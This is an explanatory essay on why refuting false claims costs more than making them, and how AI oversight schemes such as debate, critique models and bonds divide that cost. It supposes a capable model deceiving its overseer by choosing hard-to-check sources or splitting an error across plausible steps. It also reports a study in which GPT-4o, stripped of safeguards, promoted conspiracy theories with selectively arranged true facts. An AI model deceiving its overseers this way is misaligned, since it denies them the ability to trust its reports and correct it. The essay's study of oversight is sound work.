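# The cost of refuting a claim compared with making it, and how AI oversight schemes handle the difference

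## What it costs to make a claim and to refute one

A false claim usually takes less work to make than to refute. This difference shapes public argument and scientific reviewing, and it has become a practical problem in supervising AI systems, which can produce reports, proofs and computer programs faster than people can check them. Scalable oversight covers methods that let an overseer, either a person or a weaker model, judge the work of AI systems too capable or too prolific to check directly. Under any such method, it takes effort both to discover that a piece of work is wrong and to convince the overseer.

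Two well-known claims differ on whether a falsehood is harder to produce or to refute. Brandolini's law, which the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter in January 2013, says that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude (roughly ten times) more energy than producing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The paper based the scheme's usefulness on the central claim that, for models playing this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

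Brandolini offered no measurements, and exceptions are easy to find. Mathematicians dismiss many supposed proofs of famous conjectures within minutes, though the amateurs behind them may have spent years writing them. Irving and colleagues say that whether their own claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The two statements also compare different tasks. Brandolini meant the effort of saying something false. Lying in the debate game is harder, because the lie must survive to the end against an equally able opponent who gains by exposing it. Refuting a lie in the game is easier than fact-checking on the internet, because the refuter has to convince only one attentive judge.

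### Four costs

The claimant is the person or model that makes a claim and gains if others accept it. The challenger is the person or model that tries to show that the claim is false. The judge, a human or a weaker model, decides who is right. Together they face four costs: the asserting cost of making the claim, the finding cost of locating its flaw, the showing cost of presenting the flaw so that someone else can check it, and the judging cost of reaching a decision.

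Suppose a consultancy writes a 200-page report on a city's buses, with 300 statistics. On page 140 it writes that ridership rose 40 per cent after a fare cut, but the transport office's table it cites gives 4 per cent. Writing that sentence took a minute. A challenger who doesn't know where to look has to trace the statistics to their sources one by one. At ten minutes each, checking all 300 takes 50 hours, so the challenger finds the error after about 25 hours on average. Showing the error then takes perhaps ten minutes, since the challenger only has to copy out the sentence and the matching row of the table. The judge can compare the two numbers in two minutes.

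Refuting the claim here takes about 1,500 times as much effort as making it, so Brandolini's law easily holds. But nearly all of that effort goes into finding the error. If a machine does the searching, the judge still spends only two minutes, and the consultancy has no good reply because anyone can read the table. A claimant who expects a competent search does better to print the true figure, which is the situation Irving and colleagues need. Their claim can hold even if finding the error takes great effort, provided that the challenger is able to do it and the error stays easy to show and judge.

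Refuting a claim takes more effort than making it partly because the claimant may have skipped work. An author who prints a figure without spending the ten minutes needed to trace it leaves that work to the reader, who has to trace all 300 figures because the bad one looks like the rest. A challenger who cared as little about the truth could deny figures at random, spending a minute on each. That would eliminate the difference in effort, but it would also leave no reason to listen to the challenger.

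Small changes to the example move the costs separately:

- The head of the bus company reads page 140 and knows at once that 40 per cent is wrong. Finding is now almost free.
- The figure comes from the consultancy's own survey, and the raw data are private. A sceptic may suspect the number within a minute but would have to run a new survey to show that it is wrong.
- The figure is accurate, but a long strike had emptied the buses in the year before the fare cut. Everyone agrees on the numbers, and the judge has to decide whether the sentence misleads, which takes some knowledge of transport statistics and a good deal more than two minutes.

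Irving and colleagues distinguish detecting a lie from refuting it when they consider giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it works. They write that this access would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater could know for certain that its opponent was lying and still be unable to prove it to a judge who cannot read activations. They also want the debaters matched in strength, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that the weaker side cannot refute. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If so, a less capable model that has learned to predict human verdicts can replace the human judge in most debates.

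### When one counterexample is enough

Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, gave the logical reason why showing a refutation can take so much less work than finding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no amount of experience can verify a universal statement ("all As are X"), but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. On this view, every scientific law is a prohibition. The law of conservation of energy amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine, so one working machine would refute it.

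Suppose a report contains 300 statistics and claims that all of them are correct. A checker must go through all 300 to confirm the claim, but a challenger can refute it by pointing to one incorrect row in a table. That row is a witness, which is a short piece of evidence of an error, such as a counterexample or a failing software test, that a judge can check without reading the whole work. The challenger may have spent 25 hours finding the witness, but the judge doesn't have to repeat the search.

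Popper did not think the logic settled matters in practice. An observation that seems to contradict a theory may itself be wrong, because of bias or faulty measurement, so scientists have to decide whether to accept it. They can test the observation, and then test that test, but eventually they must stop at a statement they agree to accept. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows clear rules but may still be mistaken, and which a later court can quash. In the bus example, the consultancy might reply that the transport office's table contains a misprint. The judge then has a second dispute to settle, and each such reply raises the judging cost until the parties reach a statement nobody contests.

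Some claims have no possible counterexample. Popper complained that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis. He thought that Marxism had begun as a testable theory, but that its followers had rescued it from failed predictions by adding new assumptions. Any claimant can make a claim too vague to contradict, or revise it after each refutation so that the challenger has to start searching again.

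### Claims with no known short refutation

Popper pointed out that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of observations can prove it, which favours the challenger. In some computational problems, the person making the claim has the advantage, because a true claim has a short proof but no short refutation is known for a false one.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. Someone who claims that a very large Sudoku has a solution can prove it, if the claim is true, by showing the completed grid. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, however long the proof took to find. "Quickly" means that the checking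 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

If the claim that a puzzle has a solution is false, the challenger has no completed grid to show and must prove that every possible way of filling in the puzzle fails. Nobody knows a general method for producing a short proof of this. A computer might search for a month and find nothing, and the only evidence might be a record of the search about as long as the search itself. In that case, proving the claim false takes a lot of work even for a challenger who already knows it is false.

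The mirror-image class, coNP, contains the problems in which a *no* answer has a short proof. One is deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables. A single set of values that makes the formula false refutes the claim, as in Popper's case. Some problems belong to both classes, such as deciding whether a number has a factor between one and some limit. A claimant shows that it does by naming the factor. A challenger shows that it doesn't by listing the number's prime factors, all at or above the limit, and the judge multiplies them together and confirms that each is prime. Finding the factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but once someone has them, proving either answer takes little.

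Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the hardest problems in NP, which include Sudoku on ever larger grids, do not have short refutations for all their false claims. The better-known question of whether P equals NP asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. It also had no publicly known answer when Basu and Sabin wrote on 28 November 2026. If P equaled NP, then NP would equal coNP too, and every false claim about a problem in NP would have a short refutation. A proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether NP and coNP differ.

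Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-generated proof of an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The same two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain NP problems grows exponentially with their size. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97 to 95 per cent after that refutation and rose to 96 after the new proofs. The belief that finding a solution is much harder than checking one therefore remains very well supported, but some solutions have turned out to be easier to find than specialists assumed.

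Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on these classes. An overseer who can only check an answer and its explanation can handle the equivalent of NP. The overseer can judge a wider range of claims if a second system points out flaws in the answer. Because these alleged flaws may be spurious, the first system can then be allowed to point out errors in the criticism. In theory, such an exchange can settle claims for which no single short proof or refutation is known.

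### What AI changes

With language models, making a claim now takes almost no effort in many kinds of work. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, observes that AI can write a full scientific paper in minutes, with figures, citations and mathematical notation, while each submission still takes reviewers hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". The size of the imbalance depends on the task. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on a general population. But for some data-processing programs, checking someone else's code takes about as long as writing it from scratch.

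The same models can search for errors, and where a machine can also judge the results, refuting a claim may take very little work. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by the design-tool company Brilliant to resolve the P versus NP question using many AI agents. Some agents propose intermediate results, while a separate red team looks only for counterexamples. The project gives a refutation the same standing as a proof, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, determines which of either count. After about twenty hours, the project had 457 checked results and five refuted claims. Some judging remains, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its plain-language version. The project leaves that decision to another agent, and Maier points out that agents built on the same model tend to miss the same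 errors when they review text.

A claim can be easy to attack in public even when a reliable judge can check it with little effort. Both companies' November proofs came with Lean certification, which in Aaronson's view establishes correctness well beyond the normal standard of a mathematics journal. He still expected people to seize on irrelevant details, such as unused lines of Lean code, to declare the proofs fallacious, and expected those declarations to go viral. This was an exasperated expert's forecast, but it points to a real difficulty for oversight. A challenge is itself a claim, models can produce challenges as easily as anything else, and someone has to do the work of dismissing the false ones.

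Better models also help the side that is wrong. The consultancy's error was accidental, and anyone who opened the table could see it. A capable model arguing for a false figure could choose one whose source is hard to obtain, or spread the error over several steps that each look reasonable. Whether AI makes claims easier to refute overall therefore depends on how well challengers keep up with claimants, and on whether judges can follow what the challengers find.

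### Who pays under each oversight scheme

The verifier budget is all the human time, model computation and money available for finding, showing and judging flaws. A city office, for example, might have 100 staff hours a month for checking reports like the one on buses. Without help from models, the staff could check two error-free reports a month, at 50 hours each. If models did all the finding and showing, and each challenge took two minutes to judge, the staff could judge 3,000 challenges in the same 100 hours. Mistaken challenges would count toward the 3,000, so a model that raised many false alarms could use up the budget without exposing an error.

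Proposals for scalable oversight divide the work in different ways. In debate, two models argue before a judge. The models find flaws and show them to the judge, who follows the exchange and picks a winner. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* sets a demanding aim for such schemes: for any answer that people rely on, the process should end with a human who fully understands why the answer is correct. By that standard, people can leave the search for flaws to machines, but they must do enough of the judging to understand the answer themselves.

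Critique models are trained to point out flaws in a piece of work. They search for the flaws and draft the explanations, and a human judges each criticism, including the false ones. In recursive reward modeling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate a system, then use those assistants to help train and evaluate more capable systems. The assistants do much of the work of finding flaws, but people must also train each assistant and make sure that its help is sound.

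In market-style schemes, a claimant may have to post a bond, which is money or score that it loses if the claim turns out to be false. A challenger who exposes the flaw earns a reward. The lost bond can compensate the challenger for the work of finding and demonstrating the flaw, but someone still has to fund a judge to settle disputes.

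## How large the gap is in public argument and in reviewing

Nobody appears to have measured the tenfold ratio in Brandolini's law. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda made with generative AI, describes the original tweet as facetious, and Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats the law as a rule of thumb rather than an empirical finding. Measuring the ratio would require knowing how long each false claim took to produce, which the person making it seldom records. It would also require a representative sample of false claims, but people rarely bother to refute claims that nobody believes. The refutations on record therefore mostly concern claims that caught on, which may be harder to refute than most.

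Researchers have measured parts of the refuter's side, including how long a fact-check takes, how late corrections appear and how many people see them.

### Time spent on a fact-check

The computer scientist Naeemul Hassan and his colleagues reported in 2015 that professional fact-checkers took about a day to research and write an article on a typical claim. A politician can make such a claim in ten seconds. Assuming an eight-hour working day, checking the claim takes nearly 3,000 times as long as making it, far more than Brandolini's factor of ten.

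The comparison exaggerates the gap because the fact-checker can reuse the article. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that misleading claims often recur in many places and that one article can answer all the repeats. If a claim appears 500 times, a day's work comes to about a minute per appearance. Someone still has to recognise the repeats, and old answers can go out of date, since a claim about infection rates may be wrong today and correct next week.

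Some claims also take far longer to check than others. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), volunteers' checking times fell into two clusters. They could dismiss some claims by common sense, such as a report of a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, while others probably needed detailed investigation. Volunteers and paid crowdworkers were poor at judging a check's difficulty, which makes it hard to plan a fixed number of checking hours.

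Professional fact-checking has begun to shrink. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped posting.

### How late corrections arrive, and who sees them

In Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the data, so researchers can time each stage.

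*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3 per cent of the misleading posts that eventually received a Community Note had drawn a fact-checking reply within two hours. The median time to the first such reply was six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note.

The rating stage then adds several hours. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. It found that 87.9 per cent of the notes never collected enough ratings for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), also on health, found a shorter wait for the first note, 6.1 to 7.1 hours depending on the type of post, but the verdict took another 6.4 to 7.3 hours. About half the delay in those data came after a contributor had found the flaw and written it up.

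Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, review research in which a Community Note took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post had typically reached 80 per cent of its total audience. In another study they review, the average delay was 24 hours. Reposts fall by nearly half once a note is visible, but the note can only influence people who see the post after that. On 91 per cent of the posts for which someone proposed a note, X never displayed one.

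Professional fact-checks may do somewhat better. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) found that the first fact-check of a claim appeared, on average, when the claim had received 35 per cent of its online attention. The average excludes claims that nobody checked.

A correction can also fail to reach the people who believe the claim. *Debunking in a World of Tribes* (2015) traced the response to 47,780 debunking posts and found that very few followers of conspiracy pages interacted with them. Those who did often became more active on conspiracy pages afterwards. The study was observational, so the debunking posts may not have caused this increase. Committed believers may be more likely both to argue with debunkers and to keep posting.

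AI can now write Community Notes on X too. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters found 13.07 per cent of AI-written notes helpful, against 18.02 per cent of human ones, though they also rejected fewer of the AI notes as unhelpful (1.12 against 4.13 per cent). The AI notes were submitted late and so received fewer ratings, which explains part of the shortfall. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86 per cent growth in the number of helpful notes shown, mostly on posts where no human had proposed one. AI has therefore reduced the work of finding and showing errors on X, but judging is still left to volunteers, who have to rate every note.

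### The Gish gallop

A speaker in a live debate has only minutes to reply, and an opponent can exploit that limit by making far more false or misleading claims than anyone could answer. In *Debates and the Globetrotters*, Scott (1994) named this tactic after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists in front of audiences. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who then directed the National Center for Science Education, warned scientists against accepting such debates, in which the creationist usually spoke for 45 minutes or an hour.

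One of Scott's examples is the claim that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. A creationist can make this claim in one sentence, but an opponent has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens and did not doubt that it happens, and then that a scientist's fame does not make a statement true.

Suppose a speaker makes one claim every 30 seconds for 45 minutes, and each takes two minutes to answer. Answering all 90 would take three hours, so an opponent with 45 minutes can answer only 22. Even if the opponent picks the 22 worst claims and answers them well, the audience holds the 68 missing answers against the opponent. Scott called this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Listeners think the creationist may have been wrong about radiometric dating, but they wonder why the other side said nothing about polonium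 halos.

Scott was willing to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and press a single point. For formal debates, she proposed that one side speak for ten minutes on a single topic, the other reply for five, and the first respond for two. The sides would then swap roles. The format can work even though the reply gets half as long as the opening, because claims on a single topic often share a weakness, so one answer may deal with several. Scott wrote that the Institute for Creation Research, where Gish worked, refused this format every time it was offered. Her account rests on years of watching debates, mostly before audiences that already favoured the creationist, and she gave no measurements of how opinions changed.

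Competitive debaters in American schools and universities use a related practice called spreading, a blend of "speed" and "reading". They may speak at more than 300 words a minute, roughly twice the speed of conversation. Judges commonly treat an argument that the other team leaves unanswered, or "drops", as conceded, so each extra argument takes up some of the opponent's time whether or not it is any good. Both teams can spread, judges take detailed notes, and the arguments need not be false. Irving and colleagues' scheme for AI debate removes the reward for volume by letting a single refuted point decide the outcome.

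### Whether more arguments persuade more people

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments affects persuasion. Students read three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for introducing a compulsory examination. For students who believed the examination was ten years away and would never affect them, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. For students who expected to sit the examination, extra arguments helped only if they were strong. A Gish gallop should therefore work best on listeners who have little reason to think hard about what they hear.

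The person replying can also expose the rhetorical technique behind the claims instead of answering them one at a time. The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) compared this approach with giving the facts in six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. Participants read or heard an interview with a science denier, who spoke against vaccination in five experiments and against action on climate change in the other. A science advocate then gave the relevant facts, exposed the denier's technique, did both, or did not appear.

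In one script, the denier demanded that a vaccine be 100 per cent safe. The advocate could cite the vaccine's safety record and the monitoring of each batch, or could call the demand an "impossible expectation", since nobody can guarantee complete safety for any medical product, including aspirin.

Across the experiments, the debates made participants' attitudes to vaccination or climate action less favourable by 0.32 standard deviations and weakened their intention to act by 0.21. Exposing the denier's technique reduced the damage by 0.31 on both measures. Giving the facts reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Doing both added no detectable benefit, and the denier did the most damage when no advocate appeared. Schmid and Betsch also found no sign that rebuttals backfired, even among American conservatives and people who distrusted vaccines, who benefited most. This is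 some reason to doubt that the debunking posts in the 2015 study caused the extra activity on conspiracy pages.

Answering with facts and exposing techniques worked about equally well, but exposing techniques takes less preparation. Schmid and Betsch list five techniques: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective use of evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic. Deniers use the same five on many scientific subjects, so an advocate can prepare five answers and apply them to new claims. The arguments against vaccination also fall into five topics, but an advocate who answers with facts needs a new set of answers for climate change.

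The effects were modest and short-term, since Schmid and Betsch measured intentions immediately after the debate. In five of the six experiments, the audience was usually less willing to act after the debate even when an advocate had replied. None tested a barrage of dozens of claims. Exposing a technique also doesn't prove that the conclusion is false, since people sometimes defend true conclusions with bad arguments. The advocate in these experiments was always right, but a dishonest speaker could just as easily accuse an honest one of citing evidence selectively.

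### Rebuttals written by AI

Answering one person's particular reasons for a belief used to require an expert with time to spare. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo do this with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. Participants described their theory and the evidence for it, and the model replied to that evidence in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

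*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up, removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. The first experiment measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Shorter replies worked at least as well as long ones, lowering belief by 13.8 points even though they cut the model's output from about 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and the number of factual claims by a third. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so either length may still have a small advantage.

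In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for people who talked to the model about something else. A single message written for the individual kept about 79 per cent of the effect, so the person being corrected doesn't need to have a whole conversation. But only 23 per cent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale finished the full conversation on the "false" side. Most of the others still thought their theory more likely true than false, though with less confidence.

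Many popular conspiracy theories are decades old, and people have already found their flaws and published the evidence. The model mainly selects and presents the relevant evidence, which reduces the work of showing people the flaws. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested cases where much less evidence existed in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

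Belief fell by about 7 points more after these conversations than after conversations on an unrelated topic, an effect of 0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations. The conversations also lowered belief more than a fixed list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. With little known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on evidence and more often advised people to wait for it. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump theories with the model were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden, but the Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

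The same models can spread a falsehood as easily as they can refute one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), researchers told the model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

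In that study, a second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the participants received their corrections immediately, while many people who read a false post on X never see a correction.

Instructing the model to use only accurate information weakened its case for the conspiracies much more than its case against them. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 11.0 when it argued against. The 4.6-point rise came partly from true statements that the model had selected or arranged to mislead. A fact-checker who went through such an argument line by line might find nothing false in it, so finding what makes it misleading can take a lot of work.

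### Institutions that receive too many submissions

An organisation that accepts work from the public has to read a submission before rejecting it as weak. Many used to rely on the effort of writing a submission to keep numbers down. *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, a software engineer's account of office life, describes how this protection fails. The engineer used to deal with uninformed objections to a project by asking colleagues to show their work, and most gave up. Now a colleague can ask a language model for a long document that looks like a proper argument, then paste any criticism of it back into the model for another reply, so the engineer stopped answering.

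The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, met the same problem in security reports. From 2019 they paid outsiders who found real vulnerabilities. In July 2025 the lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that about 5 per cent of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people each spent half an hour or more on every report. At an hour and a half of combined time per report, the team spent about 30 hours reviewing reports for every real vulnerability found. Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports.

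Wikipedia's editors instead made articles quicker to judge. Deleting an article from the English edition normally takes a week of discussion. In August 2025 the editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator immediately delete an article with clear signs that nobody reviewed the AI's text, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references to publications that do not exist. An administrator can spot a sentence addressed to the user in seconds, without checking the article's claims. The rule may occasionally remove an article that was mostly accurate, and it misses authors who delete the signs.

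STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tightened its submission rules for 2027. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. The conference publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. The public list nevertheless held 1,665 submissions by November 2026, compared with about 800 for previous editions.

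That total doesn't show how many of the papers are wrong, but the conference would have a problem even if all of them were right. If three reviewers spent five hours each on a paper, 800 papers would take 12,000 hours and 1,665 would take about 25,000. Someone still has to judge whether the results are important and new, which a computer-checked proof can't establish. Correct reports take time to review at curl too. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected defects found with AI tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, but the maintainers still had to work through it.

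Debaters use the term "squid ink" for the honest version of the gallop, a flood of accurate and relevant points, according to *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on the website Wordorigins. Scott's later definition of the gallop, which NCSE quotes, covers information that is "accurate or not", as long as the opponent has no chance of answering it in time. A penalty for false statements would discourage the careless reports that curl received but would not reduce the work of reviewing a thousand correct papers. Limiting the number of submissions reduces the work created by both false and correct ones, but may turn away something true and useful. Reviewers with a fixed number of hours therefore need to know how many submissions are false and, separately, how long the true ones take to handle.

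## Finding one error in a long argument: sampling and proof checking

A reviewer without time to check every claim can check a few at random. If one is false, the reviewer can cite it as grounds for rejecting the work. If all of them are true, the reviewer has learned something about the rest, but often very little.

### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a report contains n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer picks b at random to check. Write C(n, b) for the number of different sets of b claims that the reviewer could pick. A set misses every error only if all its members come from the n − f true claims, and there are C(n − f, b) such sets. Every set is equally likely, so the chance of missing every error is

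C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

In a report of 40 claims with two false ones, five checks miss both errors 76 per cent of the time.

A simpler formula comes close when the reviewer checks only a small part of the report and few of its claims are false. Each check has a chance of about 1 − f/n of landing on a true claim, so the chance that all b checks do so is about (1 − f/n)^b, or roughly e^(−bf/n). Here bf/n is the average number of errors in the sample. For the 40-claim report it is 0.25, which gives a 78 per cent chance of missing both errors.

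With a single error, the exact formula reduces to 1 − b/n. In the bus report, with one wrong figure among 300, a reviewer who spends five hours checking 30 figures misses the error 90 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the reviewer must check 270 figures, which takes 45 hours, only five fewer than checking all 300. If 30 of the figures were wrong, a reviewer who checked for five hours would miss them all only about 4 per cent of the time. Random checks therefore catch frequent careless errors much more reliably than one false claim in an otherwise accurate report.

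A claimant can exploit this at no risk by padding the report with true claims. Doubling n halves bf/n, so the reviewer has to do about twice as many checks to keep the same chance of finding an error.

### What a passed check is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, study how much a reader should trust a document that has passed a partial check. Their measure, the predictive value of pass, is the probability that a document contains no false claims, given that the check found none. Let p be the probability that the document was reliable before the check, and q the chance that the check misses every error in an unreliable one. Reliable documents always pass, so Bayes' rule gives

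predictive value of pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on artificial documents assembled from two public collections of factual claims, FEVEROUS and FEVER. Both collections label each claim according to whether the evidence supports it. FEVER uses only text as evidence, while FEVEROUS also uses tables. Each document had 10, 20, 40 or 80 claims, and the unreliable documents included one, two or five claims that the evidence refuted or failed to support. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and ran 20 random checks of three, five or ten claims on each document.

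For FEVEROUS documents with two false claims, the rate of missed errors with five checks rose from 0.22 when the document had 10 claims to 0.88 when it had 80. The table gives the values the formulas predict for two false claims when half of all documents are reliable.

| Claims in the document | Chance that five checks miss both errors | Predictive value of pass after five checks | Checks needed for 80% confidence | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
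|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Passing five checks raises a reader's confidence in an 80-claim document from 50 per cent to only 53. The share of documents that pass rises from 61 per cent at 10 claims to 94 per cent at 80, so a library that tracked only its pass rate would think quality had improved. Confidence falls much less if the number of errors grows with the document. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, confidence in a document that passed fell only from 82 per cent at 10 claims to 76 per cent at 80.

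The confidence a reader needs depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad document does four times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the reader should accept a document only when at least 80 per cent confident that it is good. Reaching that confidence takes 5 checks on a document of 10 claims and 40 on a document of 80. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that an institution should either increase the number of checks with the number of claims or limit the length of the documents it accepts.

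Their experiment confirms the arithmetic more than it tests real reviewing. It used the labels in the two collections as a perfect checker, so the wording of the claims could not affect the outcome. A human who notices only half of the errors in the sample would need roughly twice as many checks. The model also gives every claim equal weight and samples uniformly. A reviewer may do better by starting with the claims the conclusion depends on, as the later discussion of budgets explains.

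The assumption that half of all documents are reliable matters too. If 90 per cent were reliable, an 80-claim document that passed five checks would have a 91 per cent chance of being free of errors, barely higher than the 90 per cent chance it had before anyone checked.

### Proofs and referees

The wrong figure on page 140 of the bus report does not make the other 299 statistics less useful. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is a conjunctive argument, which fails if any step is false. In the terms of later work on debate, it therefore has high sensitivity (ρ). If a proof has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37 per cent chance of being right.

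Sampling is least effective when a long argument contains only one error. The review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* notes that anyone can write a "proof" of a false statement with one well-hidden error, as in the schoolroom proofs that 1 = 2. A referee who reads a random tenth of the steps has a one-in-ten chance of finding the error.

Mathematicians normally publish informal proofs, which referees read to decide whether the argument convinces them. Authors leave out steps they expect an expert to fill in, and a gap can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, a panel of referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were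 99 per cent certain it was correct.

Mathematicians can also be unsure of their own proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, had finished a proof so complicated that he thought he might have missed something. He asked whether the proof could be put into Lean, the proof-checking program, which later confirmed it.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that a computer checks exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The claimant has to write out every step in a language the computer can read. Lean's kernel, a small program, then rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so nobody has to search for the error or argue about whether it is one. The theorem may still be true, but the claimant has to repair the proof before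 anyone else spends time on it.

Until recently, writing a formal proof took so much work that few authors attempted it. Hales's project to formalise the Kepler proof took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. AI has since made formal proofs far easier to write. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify by hand, and the company's model Claude wrote a complete formal version in 11 days in 2026. That version has 13 million lines, partly because it has to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite.

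### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Reading every attempt closely would take up most of a mathematician's time.

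On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At five minutes a page, one referee would need about ten working years to read them once.

Computers checked the Lean version in minutes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records a run of 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads with one checking program and about 28 minutes on 80 threads with another. The faster run amounts to about three and a half hours on a single thread. These times exclude compiling the code. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),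 after dozens of people had compiled the code themselves.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checking programs accepted it. The shorter version adds little certainty, since machines had already verified the result, but people have far less to study.

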